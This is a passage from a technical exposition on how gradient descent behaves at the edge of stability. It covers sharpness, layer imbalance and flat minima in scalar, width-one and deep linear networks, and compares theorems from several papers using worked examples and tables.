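The condition involves δ² because φ keeps shrinking while the residual decays, and the residual decays more slowly when δ is small. In one step φ can shrink by at most a factor of 1 + (ηφε)², or slightly more if p is above 1. Near the threshold ηφ is about 2, so a step removes at most a fraction of about 4ε². The size of the residual is multiplied by about 1 − δ in each step, so the squared residuals add up to roughly ε²/(2δ), and φ loses at most a fraction of about 2ε²/δ in total. If ε is no larger than δ/10, this is at most δ/50, which is small compared with the distance that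 φ has fallen below the threshold. A bound on ε that did not scale with δ would give no such guarantee, because the oscillation dies out very slowly when φ is only just below 2/η.

The theorem requires the loss to be small when φ passes below the threshold. Kreisler and colleagues do not prove that every run from S meets this requirement. Their evidence that many runs do comes from comparing them with a simpler dynamical system.

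### Holding GFS sharpness fixed

Near the end of training, φ changes much more slowly than the product p. Kreisler and colleagues therefore study an auxiliary procedure, GFS-preserving GD, that holds φ constant. At each step it computes the product that a GD step would reach and moves to the point on the current GF path with that product. Because the imbalances never change, p alone determines the state, and each step applies the same one-dimensional map to p.

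Near p = 1, this map multiplies the residual by 1 − ηφ, just as GD does on a quadratic with curvature φ. With φ = (2 − δ)/η the factor is −(1 − δ), which gives the decay rate in Theorem 3.3. The proof then shows that, under mild conditions, the loss after two steps of GD is no higher than after two steps of the auxiliary procedure, so the same rate applies to GD.

If φ is above 2/η, the residual cannot settle at zero. The product p instead cycles between two values, then four, eight and more as φ grows, and eventually moves chaotically. A bifurcation diagram plots, for each φ, the values that p keeps visiting in the long run. To draw it, Kreisler and colleagues took each point of a GD run, ran five million steps of the auxiliary procedure from it and plotted the last ten thousand. The diagram shows a single value, p = 1, for φ below 2/η, and two branches just above 2/η that split again at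 larger φ.

They then plotted the actual GD run, with its changing φ, on the same diagram. GD stayed very close to the auxiliary procedure's long-run values, deviating slightly near where the branches split. In this picture, GD oscillates between the branches, and the oscillation slowly lowers φ. As φ approaches 2/η, the branches move closer together, so the oscillation shrinks. When φ reaches the threshold, p is already very near 1, the loss is tiny, and Theorem 3.3 covers the rest of the descent.

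That run started from (12.5, 12.5, 0.05, 0.05) with η = 0.01 and a threshold of 200. Its initial GFS sharpness is about 312.5, above the cap of 283, so the start lies outside S. GD still follows the diagram, which suggests that the cap comes from the method of proof more than from the behavior of GD.

When all the weights are equal, GD is identical to the auxiliary procedure because there is no imbalance to remove. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out the two-weight case exactly. The minimum loses stability at η = 1. For η between 1 and √5 − 1 ≈ 1.24, GD settles into a cycle of two points, one with curvature below 2/η and one with curvature above it. Further doublings of the cycle accumulate at η ≈ 1.302, beyond which GD is chaotic except in windows where it is periodic. At η = 2 the chaotic motion has an explicit solution, and above that value trajectories can escape to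 infinity. GFS sharpness is constant throughout, so a φ that never rises does not by itself guarantee convergence. When the weights are unequal, GD reaches a minimum because φ can decrease.

The theorem also guarantees that φ falls or stays level from points in S where the motion is irregular. Kreisler and colleagues found points in S where the auxiliary procedure has a period above 512 or no period.

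### A depth-four network

Kreisler and colleagues' main illustration is a depth-four network with η = 0.2, so the threshold is 10. Over 10,000 steps the loss oscillates as it falls to zero, while φ decreases steadily and stops slightly below 10.

They also ran GD from a grid of starting points, described by their initial φ and product, and sorted the results by whether φ fell at every step, rose at some step, or diverged. S covers much but not all of the region where φ falls at every step. When φ rose, it tended to do so in the first few steps, after which GD entered S.

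The imbalance formula explains those early rises. For weights in equal pairs (x, x, y, y), the only nonzero imbalance is C = x² − y², and the GFS sharpness φ is 2√(C² + 4). Each GD step multiplies C by 1 − η²ε²p, so φ rises whenever η²ε²p exceeds 2 and C is not zero. With η = 0.2, this happens when the product p is above about 4.4. Suppose x² = 2.5 and y² = 2, so p = 5. From this point, GF converges to a minimum with sharpness 4.12. The first GD step multiplies C by −2.2, which raises φ to 4.57, and GD converges to a minimum with sharpness 4.51. GD that starts far outside S can therefore end at a sharper minimum than GF in a deep scalar network, as it can in the two-weight one.

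High loss can also have the opposite effect and push GD far below the threshold. Kreisler and colleagues give the start (2.572, 2.572, 0.656, 0.656), again with η = 0.2. Running the updates gives these values:

| Step | Product p | Loss | Imbalance C | GFS sharpness φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.85 | 1.70 | 6.19 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 4.19 | 5.09 | 3.79 | 8.56 |
| 2 | 3.04 | 2.08 | −2.68 | 6.69 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −1.32 | 4.80 |
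| 4 | 0.40 | 0.18 | −1.31 | 4.79 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | −1.30 | 4.77 |

GF from this start would end at sharpness 13. GD ends at 4.77, which is less than half the threshold and close to the minimum possible value of 4. The drop takes three steps because the residual is large and each step removes a large fraction of the imbalance. When φ crosses 10, the loss is 5.1, whereas Theorem 3.3 would require it to be below 0.001. The start is also outside S, since the first GD step changes the sign of both small weights.

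If the run started with the same φ but a product of 1.1, the first step would remove only about 0.04% of the imbalance instead of 39%. Grid runs that start this way, with φ above 10 and a product fairly close to 1, end very near 10. The final sharpness in this network therefore depends on the size of the residual as φ crosses the threshold.

### The earlier proof for paired weights

The closest earlier result covers the same paired depth-four network. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain why the sharpness of deep networks ends so close to 2/η when that of shallow ones ends well below it. They simulated three runs from the same starting point, with thresholds of 8, 10 and 12, and the sharpness in each run ended near its threshold.

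Their analysis follows GD two steps at a time, so that the change of sign at each step drops out. Let a be the amount by which √C exceeds its value at a minimum of sharpness exactly 2/η, and let b = xy − 1. For small η, two steps change these quantities approximately as follows:

a ← a − 4η^(3/2)b²

b ← b + 8η^(1/2)ab − 16b³

While a is positive, φ is above the threshold, and the ab term makes the oscillation grow while the cubic term limits it. These effects balance on the parabola b² = ½η^(1/2)a in the (a, b) plane. GD approaches this parabola and then moves along it towards b = 0. On the parabola, the excess a shrinks by a fraction of about 2η² every two steps, so φ slows down as it approaches the threshold and barely passes it. The parabola meets b = 0 at a = −η^(3/2)/8, where the final sharpness is about 2/η − η/2, or 9.9 for η = 0.2.

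In a two-weight network the cubic term is missing from the approximation. Expanding the exact update at φ = 2/η gives a small cubic term, with coefficient 4η⁴ instead of 16, or 0.0064 at η = 0.2. This term barely limits the oscillation, which grows until the residual is large, and φ drops well below the threshold within a few steps. The two-weight run with η = 0.25 is an example. Zhu and colleagues find that the two-step path in this case is roughly an ellipse around the minimum with sharpness 2/η, so locally a sharper start tends to end at a flatter minimum.

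The pairing of the weights is somewhat realistic, since Zhu and colleagues observed in simulations that small weights become equal during training even when they start unequal. The formula for r helps explain this. Near the threshold, r is about ε² for the two small weights of a nearly paired network, but only about η²ε² for a small weight and a large one. GD therefore equalizes the small weights long before it removes much of the imbalance that determines φ.

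Zhu and colleagues prove that, from a region of starting points above the threshold 2/η, GD converges to a minimum with sharpness between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η. The theorem requires η < 1/(8,000,000K²), where K is a large unspecified constant. Kreisler and colleagues point out that this limits the step size to below 10⁻¹². At such a step size, the threshold is above two trillion, and the two large weights at a minimum near the threshold are above one million. Zhu and colleagues' simulations show the predicted behavior at step sizes from 0.01 to 0.25, far larger than the proof allows.

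| | Zhu and colleagues | Kreisler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | depth four, weights in equal pairs | scalar networks of any depth |
| Step size | below 10⁻¹² | any size for which S contains the start |
| Final sharpness | within 20η/3 of 2/η | at least (2/η)(1 − δ) |
| Condition at the threshold | none, the proof follows the whole run | loss at most δ²/200 |

Kreisler and colleagues' result applies to realistic step sizes, but Zhu and colleagues' result is more complete within its narrow range because it proves, rather than assumes, that GD reaches the threshold with a small loss. The approximate two-step equations also yield a bifurcation diagram, but it only roughly resembles the GD run. The diagram with φ held fixed matches the run much more closely and exists for every scalar network.

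Both results leave open how GD behaves globally. Zhu and colleagues show numerically that, in the depth-four network, the boundary between starting points that lead to convergence and those that lead to divergence is fractal, and that GD started near this boundary often oscillates chaotically before it settles on the parabola. This is why their theorem covers only a local region. They extended it to a model in which x and y are vectors, but that proof needs a small artificial change to the weights during training to keep GD from converging to an unstable point.

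They also compared the parabola with a real five-layer network trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. Its sharpness converged to 199.97, just below the threshold of 200, and near the end its two-step path closely followed a parabola.

### The stable-set objection

In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) give a more general theory of the edge of stability. They argue that GD at the edge approximately follows a constrained path, on which each step lowers the loss and then returns to a "stable set" of weights. The set contains the points where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the gradient has no component along u, the eigenvector of the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Kreisler and colleagues argue that this theory does not cover scalar networks, because there the set is too badly behaved for the path to exist.

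The gradient of the scalar network's loss is εp times the vector (1/w₁, …, 1/w_D). Near a minimum, u points in the same direction, so the gradient's component along u is nonzero unless ε = 0. The only points of the stable set with small loss are therefore the minima. Kreisler and colleagues also computed this component numerically for depth three. The only other points where it vanished had a product of ½ and two equal smallest weights, which gives a loss of 1/8. At depth three, a continuous path within the stable set therefore keeps a loss of either 0 or 1/8 throughout.

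Those other points also break Damian and colleagues' assumption that the eigenvector u is unique. At p = ½ the Hessian's off-diagonal entries, p(2p − 1)/(w_i w_j), are all zero, and the diagonal entries are p²/w_i². If the two smallest weights are equal, the largest eigenvalue occurs twice, so u is not unique.

The calculation near the minima is solid, so their theorem cannot explain why scalar networks converge near 2/η. However, this objection may not apply to networks that fit many examples. A scalar network fits one number, so near a minimum the only direction that changes the loss is the sharpest one. A network that fits many examples can lower its loss in other directions while the gradient along u stays at zero, and its stable set need not split in this way.

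## Width-one networks trained on data

A scalar network fits a single number. To fit training data with many inputs that vary in many directions, a width-one network replaces the first layer's weight with a vector u that has one entry per input variable. Each layer still has one neuron, and the later weights v₁, …, v_(D−1) remain single numbers, so the output for an input x is (u·x) times their product. The network computes only linear functions, so exact calculation is still possible. But unlike in the scalar case, GD does not always shrink the imbalance between layers, and the balanced minimum need not be the flattest.

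### A large irrelevant feature and a small relevant one

Liu and colleagues study a two-layer network with two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, which have mean zero and variances λ₁ and λ₂ (in this section, λ with a subscript is a variance, not a sharpness). The target is x₂, so x₁ is irrelevant, but x₁ has a much larger variance, with λ₁ at least 100 and λ₁λ₂ at most 1. This setup follows an observation by Rosenfeld and Risteski that large features with little relation to the label, such as an image's background color, drive the oscillations at the edge of stability.

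The network's output is v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), and its loss, averaged over all inputs, is

L = ½λ₁(vu₁)² + ½λ₂(vu₂ − 1)².

Every minimum has u₁ = 0 and vu₂ = 1, and its sharpness is the larger of λ₁v² and λ₂(v² + u₂²). The first term is usually larger, because a change in u₁ affects the output in proportion to both v and the large input x₁. Flat minima therefore have a small v and a large u₂.

GF conserves the imbalance C = u₁² + u₂² − v². If training starts with v = u₂ and a tiny u₁, then C is almost zero and GF ends close to v = u₂ = 1. Liu and colleagues prove that the sharpness there is at least λ₁ − 1. For GD with a step size η between 2/λ₁ and 0.1, they prove that the loss converges to zero and the final sharpness is at most 2/η, up to an arbitrarily small margin.

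With λ₁ = 100 and η = 0.1, these bounds are the values given earlier, 99 for GF and 20 for GD. The table also uses λ₂ = 0.01 and the initialization v = u₂ = 0.4, u₁ = 0.005, which satisfies the theorem's conditions.

| | v | u₂ | Imbalance C | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | about 0 | 16 |
| GF end point | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 0 | 100 |
| Minimum exactly at the threshold | 0.45 | 2.24 | 4.8 | 20 |
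| Flattest minimum | 0.10 | 10.0 | 99.99 | 1 |

The balanced minimum is a hundred times sharper than the flattest one. To reduce the sharpness from 100 to 20, gradient descent has to make the layers less balanced.

The theorem's contribution is to prove that GD converges even though φ starts at about five times the threshold. Kreisler and colleagues' theorem for scalar networks covers φ only up to about 1.4 times the threshold.

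### Why gradient descent can increase the imbalance

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product vu, the weight vector of the linear function that the network computes. A GD step changes u by −ηvg and v by −η(u·g). As in the scalar case, the first-order changes in ‖u‖² and v² cancel, which leaves

C_new − C = η²[v²‖g‖² − (u·g)²].

This is the squared length of the first layer's step minus that of the second layer's step, so C grows whenever the first layer takes the longer step. Yoo and colleagues prove this identity for two-layer networks trained on arbitrary data, in a form that separates two effects:

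C_new = C(1 − η²‖g‖²) + η²‖u‖²‖g‖² sin²θ,

where θ is the angle between u and g. The first part is the scalar rule. The second part is never negative, and it vanishes when the data vary along a single direction, because u and g then lie on the same line. (Any part of u outside the directions in the data never moves, and Yoo and colleagues leave it out of C.) With one data direction, GD therefore pulls C towards zero, provided η‖g‖ is below √2. With several, u can be large and still almost perpendicular to g. Then v hardly moves, u takes the longer step, and C grows.

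This happens in the two-feature example whenever training oscillates. Suppose GD is at the threshold, with v² = 0.2 and u₁ = 0.05. The next step moves u₁ by 0.1, to −0.05, but lowers v by only 0.011. The imbalance therefore rises by 0.1² − 0.011² ≈ 0.0099. The balanced minimum and a minimum at the threshold differ in imbalance by 4.8, so it takes several hundred such steps to get from one to the other.

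Between bursts of oscillation, u₁ is close to zero and the example behaves like a scalar network. The gradient then points almost along u, so C shrinks, though by less than a millionth of its value per step when λ₂ = 0.01 and η = 0.1.

### Falling bounds, not a fall at every step

In this model GFS sharpness depends only on C:

φ = λ₁(√(C² + 4) − C)/2,

as long as λ₁v² is the larger of the two terms in the sharpness. A higher C means a lower φ, so φ falls during the bursts and rises slightly in the quiet steps between them. In the example, no quiet step raises φ by more than 0.0001, but that is enough to rule out a fall at every step.

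The falling upper and lower bounds that Liu and colleagues prove allow for these small rises. Both bounds depend on the changing weights only through u₂, which increases at every step. For λ₁ = 100 and η = 0.1 the formulas give:

| u₂ | Lower bound on φ | Upper bound on φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 97 | 114 |
| 1.00 | 65 | 75 |
| 2.24 | 19.6 | 20.9 |

The band is 17 wide at the start and 1.3 wide at the end, so φ can fluctuate a little inside it but has to fall by about 80 overall.

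They also criticise the use of GFS sharpness. Proving that φ falls does not bound the sharpness λ at the weights GD visits, so it does not immediately explain the edge of stability. In the example, φ starts near 100 while λ starts near 16. The criticism is fair, but φ can still be used to compare the end points of GF and GD.

They also bound λ along the rest of the path. It first rises while staying between 1.1/η and 1.7/η, and then stays between 1.5/η and 4.71/η. With η = 0.1, these ranges are 11 to 17 and 15 to 47, so "near the threshold" includes values more than twice the threshold. A further theorem covers one full cycle for a smaller set of starting points. The sharpness climbs above 2.37/η and then falls below 2/η + η, which in the example means from above 23.7 to below 20.1. In their simulations this cycle repeats, with a spike in the loss each time. In scalar networks, by contrast,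 λ jumps around 2/η from the beginning, and the loss falls smoothly after the first few steps.

### The cap on one weight

These theorems apply to a modified GD, in which Liu and colleagues cap the size of u₁ at about 0.53/√λ₁ (0.053 in the example). Each step multiplies v by 1 − ηλ₁u₁², apart from a small push towards fitting x₂. With the cap and η = 0.1, that factor never drops below 0.97. Without the cap, a large u₁ can shrink v almost to zero or change its sign. Training then recovers extremely slowly, because the gradients for u₁ and u₂ are both proportional to v. Some runs don't need the cap, and one uncapped run of 15,000 steps with η = 1/30 looked much like the capped ones.

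The theorems also require u₁ not to start too close to zero, probably for a reason related to a result from Yoo and colleagues. They found that the behavior of GD at the edge of stability in their own two-layer model depends on numerical precision. With higher precision, the sharpness climbed further before it dropped, and the loss sometimes blew up instead of recovering. They suggest that the displacement along the sharpest direction shrinks exponentially while λ is below 2/η, and that higher precision lets it become smaller, so it takes longer to grow back while the sharpness keeps rising. In the same test, the loss of a small three-layer nonlinear network did not blow up, though higher precision again delayed the drop in sharpness. It is therefore unclear how far the guarantee of 20 would hold for uncapped GD in exact arithmetic.

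### A stable set that does not split

In a scalar network, the stable set in Damian and colleagues' theory splits into pieces. Liu and colleagues show that adding a second input is enough to remove this problem. At weights with u₁ = 0, λ₁v² between 1/η and 2/η, and vu₂ between 0 and 1, the sharpest direction is the u₁ axis, and the gradient along it, λ₁v²u₁, is zero. These points all belong to the stable set, and the loss can fall continuously to zero as vu₂ approaches 1. Unlike in the scalar case, the steep direction belongs to x₁ while the remaining error belongs to x₂. This convenient separation is a feature of one model, so the example shows that the problem does not affect all linear networks, but not that the stable set is well behaved in general.

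On this set, v grows along the constrained path of Damian and colleagues until λ₁v² reaches 2/η and then stays constant, while u₂ keeps growing. From then on, each step multiplies the loss by (1 − 2λ₂/λ₁)². This factor doesn't depend on η because a larger η speeds up the update of u₂ but lowers v² in proportion, and the two effects cancel. For GD itself, they prove that a close proxy for the loss decays at a similar rate, also independent of η, until u₂ reaches half its final value.

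In this model, a larger step size therefore leads to a flatter minimum but not to faster training. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, increasing the step size eventually slowed training. Reducing the loss from 0.32 to 0.22 took about 5,000 steps at η = 0.1 and about 11,000 at η = 0.3, and the best step size was near 0.12.

### Dataset difficulty

In the two-feature example, GF ends at a sharp solution because the network has to fit a weak feature. The product vu₂ must reach 1 although x₂ hardly varies, and v grows in the process. A large v then magnifies changes along the strong feature x₁. Yoo and colleagues turn this into a formula for real data sets and any depth D.

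Take N training examples and split the inputs into r perpendicular directions (the singular value decomposition of the data matrix). For direction i:

- σ_i, the singular value, is the square root of the summed squares of the inputs along that direction, with σ₁ the largest.
- d_i is the part of the labels that the network must fit using that direction.

The dataset difficulty is

Q = d₁²/σ₁² + d₂²/σ₂² + … + d_r²/σ_r².

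Q is the squared length of the shortest weight vector that lets a plain linear model fit all the labels. A direction in input space adds a lot to Q if the labels depend on it but the inputs barely vary along it. The scalar network with target Φ has Q = Φ², and the two-feature example has Q = 1.

Suppose the network starts balanced, with every layer the same size. GF keeps it balanced, and at the end each later weight has square Q^(1/D). A nudge to u along the strongest data direction passes through D − 1 such weights, so the curvature it meets is about

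Ŝ = (σ₁²/N) · Q^((D−1)/D).

Yoo and colleagues call Ŝ the predicted sharpness. The exact sharpness lies between two bounds, each equal to Ŝ plus a small term. On the image data below, the larger of these terms averages at most 5.5. For the two-feature example, Ŝ is λ₁, which is consistent with the bound λ₁ − 1.

They computed Ŝ for random sets of cat and dog pictures from CIFAR-10, with 50 sets of each size:

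| Examples N | Difficulty Q | Ŝ, depth 2 | Ŝ, depth 3 | Ŝ, depth 4 | Ŝ, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 283 | 249 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,111 | 1,161 | 1,193 |
| 1,000 | 44.4 | 5,243 | 9,876 | 13,555 | 16,391 |

More examples make the data harder to fit, and Ŝ rises with Q. The effect of depth depends on whether Q is above or below 1. The exponent (D−1)/D grows from ½ towards 1 as depth D increases, and raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. When Q is below 1, the balanced weights are also below 1, so each extra layer shrinks the change in u.

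The formula also explains part of progressive sharpening. With an ordinary random start, the average sharpness of the two-layer model is about 265 with either 100 or 1,000 examples. The expected sharpness at the end of GF is at least 514 with 100 examples and at least 5,325 with 1,000, so GF increases sharpness by a factor of at least about 2 and 20, respectively.

### Testing the prediction on wider networks

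Yoo and colleagues then used GF to train much wider networks from standard random starts, which are not balanced, and compared the final sharpness with Ŝ across 50 random data sets for each architecture. The correlation was 0.99 for a linear network of depth 5 and width 2,048 trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images, and 0.81 for a network of depth 4 and width 1,024 with the tanh activation (a smooth S-shaped function) trained on 100 pictures of house numbers. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 across all the tanh networks tested. The lowest correlation, 0.60, was in one setting with the SiLU activation, a smooth relative of the rectifier.

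These correlations show that Ŝ ranks data sets well for a fixed architecture. They don't show that it gets the size right, and the average values on CIFAR-10 show that it often does not. All the trained networks in this table have width 1,024:

| | N = 100, depth 3 | N = 100, depth 5 | N = 300, depth 3 | N = 300, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction Ŝ | 283 | 231 | 1,111 | 1,193 |
| Linear | 518 | 479 | 1,502 | 1,897 |
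| Tanh | 266 | 243 | 552 | 670 |
| SiLU | 97 | 59 | 234 | 188 |

The linear networks end up sharper than predicted, by a factor of up to about two, and the SiLU networks end up several times flatter than predicted. As predicted, extra layers lower the sharpness of the linear and tanh networks at N = 100 and raise it at N = 300. Contrary to the prediction, deeper SiLU networks are flatter at both sizes. Ŝ therefore predicts which data sets are hard well, the effect of depth fairly well, and the absolute sharpness of a nonlinear network poorly.

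### Where the flattest minimum lies

For depth 2, the theory also covers unbalanced minima. At a minimum with imbalance C, the second-layer weight satisfies

v² = (√(C² + 4Q) − C)/2,

and the sharpness is at most (σ₁²v² + Σd_i²/v²)/N. Raising C lowers v², which shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. This upper bound is smallest at

C̃ = σ₁Q/√(Σd_i²) − √(Σd_i²)/σ₁.

With a single data direction, Q is d₁²/σ₁² and the two terms cancel, so the best imbalance is zero, as in the scalar network. With several directions, C̃ is never negative, and it is zero only if every direction that matters for the labels is as strong as the strongest one. Real data are far from this case, and C̃ averages 6 on the CIFAR-10 sets with 100 examples and 1,246 on those with 1,000.

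With 1,000 examples, the same averages give an upper bound on sharpness of about 56 at C̃ and a sharpness of about 5,243 at a balanced minimum. In both the scalar and vector cases, GD tends to move C towards the value that gives flat minima, which is zero in the scalar case and large and positive in the vector case.

In the CIFAR-10 runs of Yoo and colleagues, C kept rising but stayed well below C̃. They conclude that φ falls during training in their model while C is below both C̃ and the value at which the GD update stops increasing C. They checked these conditions in their runs but did not prove that training maintains them. The quiet steps in the two-feature example show that the second condition can fail.

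General theory of GD near the flattest minima is beginning to cover these cases. The three regimes that MacDonald and colleagues found in 2025 applied to models with one scalar output and an isolated flattest minimum. In *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) extend that analysis to regression with any number of observations and allow the flattest minima to form a continuous surface, which they show is essential for matrix factorization. Among the minima near that surface, the sharpness grows quadratically with distance from it.

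### What mini-batches add

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of B examples. The identity for C still holds at each step if g is the gradient of the batch. Averaging over the random choice of batch gives the theorem of Yoo and colleagues, which in terms of variances reads

E[C after SGD] − C after GD = η² · (N − B)/(B(N − 1)) · (v²T − U).

Here both methods take one step from the same weights. T is the variance of the single-example gradients g, summed over all directions, and U is the variance of u·g. Gradient noise lengthens the steps of both layers, but the first layer is affected by noise in every data direction and the second only by noise along u. If the noise spreads over many directions, v²T is likely to exceed U, in which case SGD raises C more than GD does.

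The factor containing B is zero for a full batch. With N = 1,000, it is about 0.01 for batches of 100, about 0.1 for batches of 10 and 1 for single examples. Small batches and large steps therefore strengthen the effect. In the CIFAR-10 runs, C increased very little under full-batch GD, and the increase was nearly independent of the step size, whereas under SGD C clearly increased when B was small and η large. The SGD runs with small B and large η also showed the least progressive sharpening.

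With one data direction, the theorem gives the opposite result for positive C. In that case both methods shrink the imbalance, and SGD shrinks it more, which again leads towards flatter minima.

The theorem compares only one step from a shared starting point, and Yoo and colleagues state that it does not fully prove that SGD ends with a larger C or a lower sharpness. It also applies only to depth 2. SGD's noise shrinks toward zero as the network fits its data, because every single-example gradient is proportional to that example's residual.

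If the labels are noisy, the residuals never all reach zero, and SGD does not necessarily favor flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) exactly solves a model with label noise and finds that the sharpness SGD reaches depends mainly on how uneven that noise is. Sufficiently uneven noise can make the solution arbitrarily sharp.

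## Deep linear networks with full weight matrices

A deep linear network of depth L multiplies its input by weight matrices W₁, …, W_L in turn, and each layer can have any number of neurons. It computes only linear functions, but it has far more minima than a network with one neuron per layer. GD cannot end at a minimum flatter than the flattest one, so how much it can reduce sharpness relative to GF depends on how much sharper GF's solution is than that minimum.

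### The lowest possible sharpness

Take a network with one output, and let w* be the shortest vector of regression weights that fits the data best. Marion and Chizat bound S_min, the lowest sharpness of any minimum. With the factor ½ in the loss, which they leave out, their bounds read

L a ‖w*‖^(2−2/L) ≤ S_min ≤ ‖w*‖^(2−2/L) √((2L−1)Λ² + (L−1)²a²).

The constant a is the mean square of the inputs along the direction of w*, and Λ is their largest mean square along any direction. The bounds do not depend on the network's width. If ‖w*‖ = a = 1 and Λ = 2, then S_min lies between 10 and 12.5 for ten layers and between 100 and 103 for a hundred layers, so in very deep networks it grows in proportion to depth.

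The lower bound has a short proof for whitened inputs, which have the same mean square in every direction and no correlations. Send a signal of length 1 along w* through the network. Let f_k be its length when it arrives at layer k, and let b_k be the largest factor by which the layers after k can amplify any signal. A nudge of length δ to W_k can then change the output for this signal by f_k b_k δ. If the nudge is spread over all layers in the best proportions, the curvature is at least

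f₁²b₁² + f₂²b₂² + … + f_L²b_L².

The signal enters layer k with length f_k and leaves the network with length ‖w*‖. The layers from k onwards amplify it by at most b_(k−1), so b_(k−1)f_k ≥ ‖w*‖. Since f₁ = b_L = 1, the product of the L terms f_k b_k is at least ‖w*‖^(L−1). For a fixed product, the sum of squares is smallest when all the terms are equal, so here it is at least L‖w*‖^(2−2/L). This bound equals the depth L for a scalar network with target 1, and 2Φ for two weights with target Φ, as before.

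Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, had already found the exact value for whitened data and any number of outputs:

S_min = L σ^(2−2/L),

where σ is the largest singular value of the target matrix. A network reaches this value if the largest singular value of every layer is σ^(1/L), so that each layer contributes an equal share of the amplification.

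No minimum is stable for GD once the step size η exceeds 2/S_min, where S_min is the lowest sharpness of any minimum. Because S_min grows roughly in proportion to the depth L, the largest usable step size shrinks roughly as 1/L. Marion and Chizat trained networks of several depths, with 50 random starts for each step size, and at every depth training began to fail at step sizes close to the predicted limit.

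The two bounds are far apart when a is much smaller than Λ, which happens when the labels depend on directions in which the inputs hardly vary. In the example with one large irrelevant feature and one small relevant one, a is 0.01, Λ is 100 and L is 2, so the bounds are 0.02 and about 173, while the true minimum is 1.

### Flat minima need not be balanced

*Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2025) gives a formula for the sharpness at an arbitrary minimum, which Mulayoff and Michaeli had considered intractable to find. Matrix factorization means fitting a product of matrices directly to a target matrix, and it has the same Hessian at its minima as a deep linear network on whitened data. Kamber and Parhi use the formula to show that a minimum is flattest if, for every layer, the largest gain of the layers before it times the largest gain of the layers after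 it equals σ^(1−1/L).

With two layers this condition is also necessary, and the sharpness at a minimum is the sum of the two layers' squared largest singular values. For a target with singular values 5 and 1, the layers diag(√5, 2) and diag(√5, ½) fit it with the minimum sharpness, 5 + 5 = 10, although their second entries differ by a factor of four. Kamber and Parhi use this kind of case to correct an earlier claim that flat minima must be balanced.

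*On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) proves that, with two layers, every balanced minimum is still a flattest one. Steepest descent on the squared imbalance, started from any minimum, also ends at a flattest minimum.

### Gradient flow from small weights

At any width, GF conserves the imbalance between neighboring layers, which is now the matrix W_(k+1)ᵀW_(k+1) − W_kW_kᵀ. If all the weights start close to zero, the imbalances stay close to zero while the weights grow.

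This determines the structure of the weights at the end point. Suppose the imbalances are exactly zero and the network has one output. The last layer is then a single row, so W_LᵀW_L has rank one. Since W_(L−1)W_(L−1)ᵀ equals W_LᵀW_L, layer L−1 also has rank one and the same norm, and its output lies along the only direction to which the last layer responds. The same argument applies to each layer below, down to the first. Every layer therefore passes on one signal and scales it by the same factor, ‖w*‖^(1/L).

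Marion and Chizat prove an approximate version for small but nonzero starting weights. They define a number, here called ω, that measures the size and imbalance of the starting weights and goes to zero with them. Throughout GF, three things hold:

- In each layer, the squares of all singular values except the largest add up to at most ω.
- The squared largest singular values of any two layers differ by at most ω.
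- The squared cosine between the main output direction of one layer and the main input direction of the next is at least 1 − ω/σ², where σ is the next layer's largest singular value.

They also prove that GF converges from such a start to a solution with sharpness at most 4κ S_min, where κ is the condition number of the data, the ratio of the largest to the smallest mean square of the inputs over all directions. The factor 4κ does not depend on width or depth.

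The theorem requires the inputs to vary in every direction, ‖w*‖ to be at least 1, and 32L√ω to be at most 1. With ten layers, the last condition requires ω to be below 0.00001, so in layers of size 5 × 5 the starting entries must be smaller than about 0.0004, far below ordinary starting scales. The factor 4 is probably larger than necessary. On whitened data, as the starting weights shrink to zero, the layers approach the equal norms that Mulayoff and Michaeli showed are sufficient for a flattest minimum, so the ratio of the sharpness to S_min approaches 1.

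However, the ratio does depend on κ. In the example with two features, κ is 10,000, so the theorem allows a ratio of up to 40,000, and the actual ratio is 100. Sharpness "within a constant factor" can therefore still leave GD a lot of room to reduce it when the data are badly conditioned, as image data usually are.

### Gradient flow from a residual start

Many practical networks have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Their linear counterpart is a network whose weight matrices start near the identity. For whitened data and square layers that start exactly at the identity, Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that GF can only converge to a flattest minimum. This again follows from conservation, since the identity start is perfectly balanced and GF preserves that balance. GD therefore cannot reach a flatter minimum than GF at any step size.

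Marion and Chizat initialize each layer as the identity plus random noise that shrinks with depth and width. A fixed projection after the last layer gives a single output. They prove that, with high probability, GF converges if the initial loss is close enough to its minimum, and that each layer moves only a distance of order 1/L. The final sharpness is again at most a constant times κ S_min. The constant depends only on the amount of noise. It is larger than 256 in the proof, so the theorem shows how the sharpness scales but not its actual size.

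Mulayoff and Michaeli tested how initialization affects ReLU networks trained with SGD to denoise images of handwritten digits. With identity initialization, the largest step size that still converged fell as 1/L, where L is the depth, and the lowest measured sharpness rose roughly linearly with L, as the theory for linear networks predicts. With ordinary random initialization, the networks ended at sharper minima and could not be trained with such large steps.

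### Starting scale against step size

Marion and Chizat ran GD on ten-layer networks with five inputs, using 50 examples, and varied the scale of the random starting weights and the step size. Their targets have ‖w*‖ = 1 and their inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions, so a is close to 1. With their loss, which omits the factor of ½, S_min is therefore about 20.

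| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Threshold relative to S_min |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 400 | about 20 times |
| 0.02 | 100 | about 5 times |
| 0.07 | 29 | about 1.4 times |
| 0.1 | 20 | about equal |
| 0.2 | 10 | about half |

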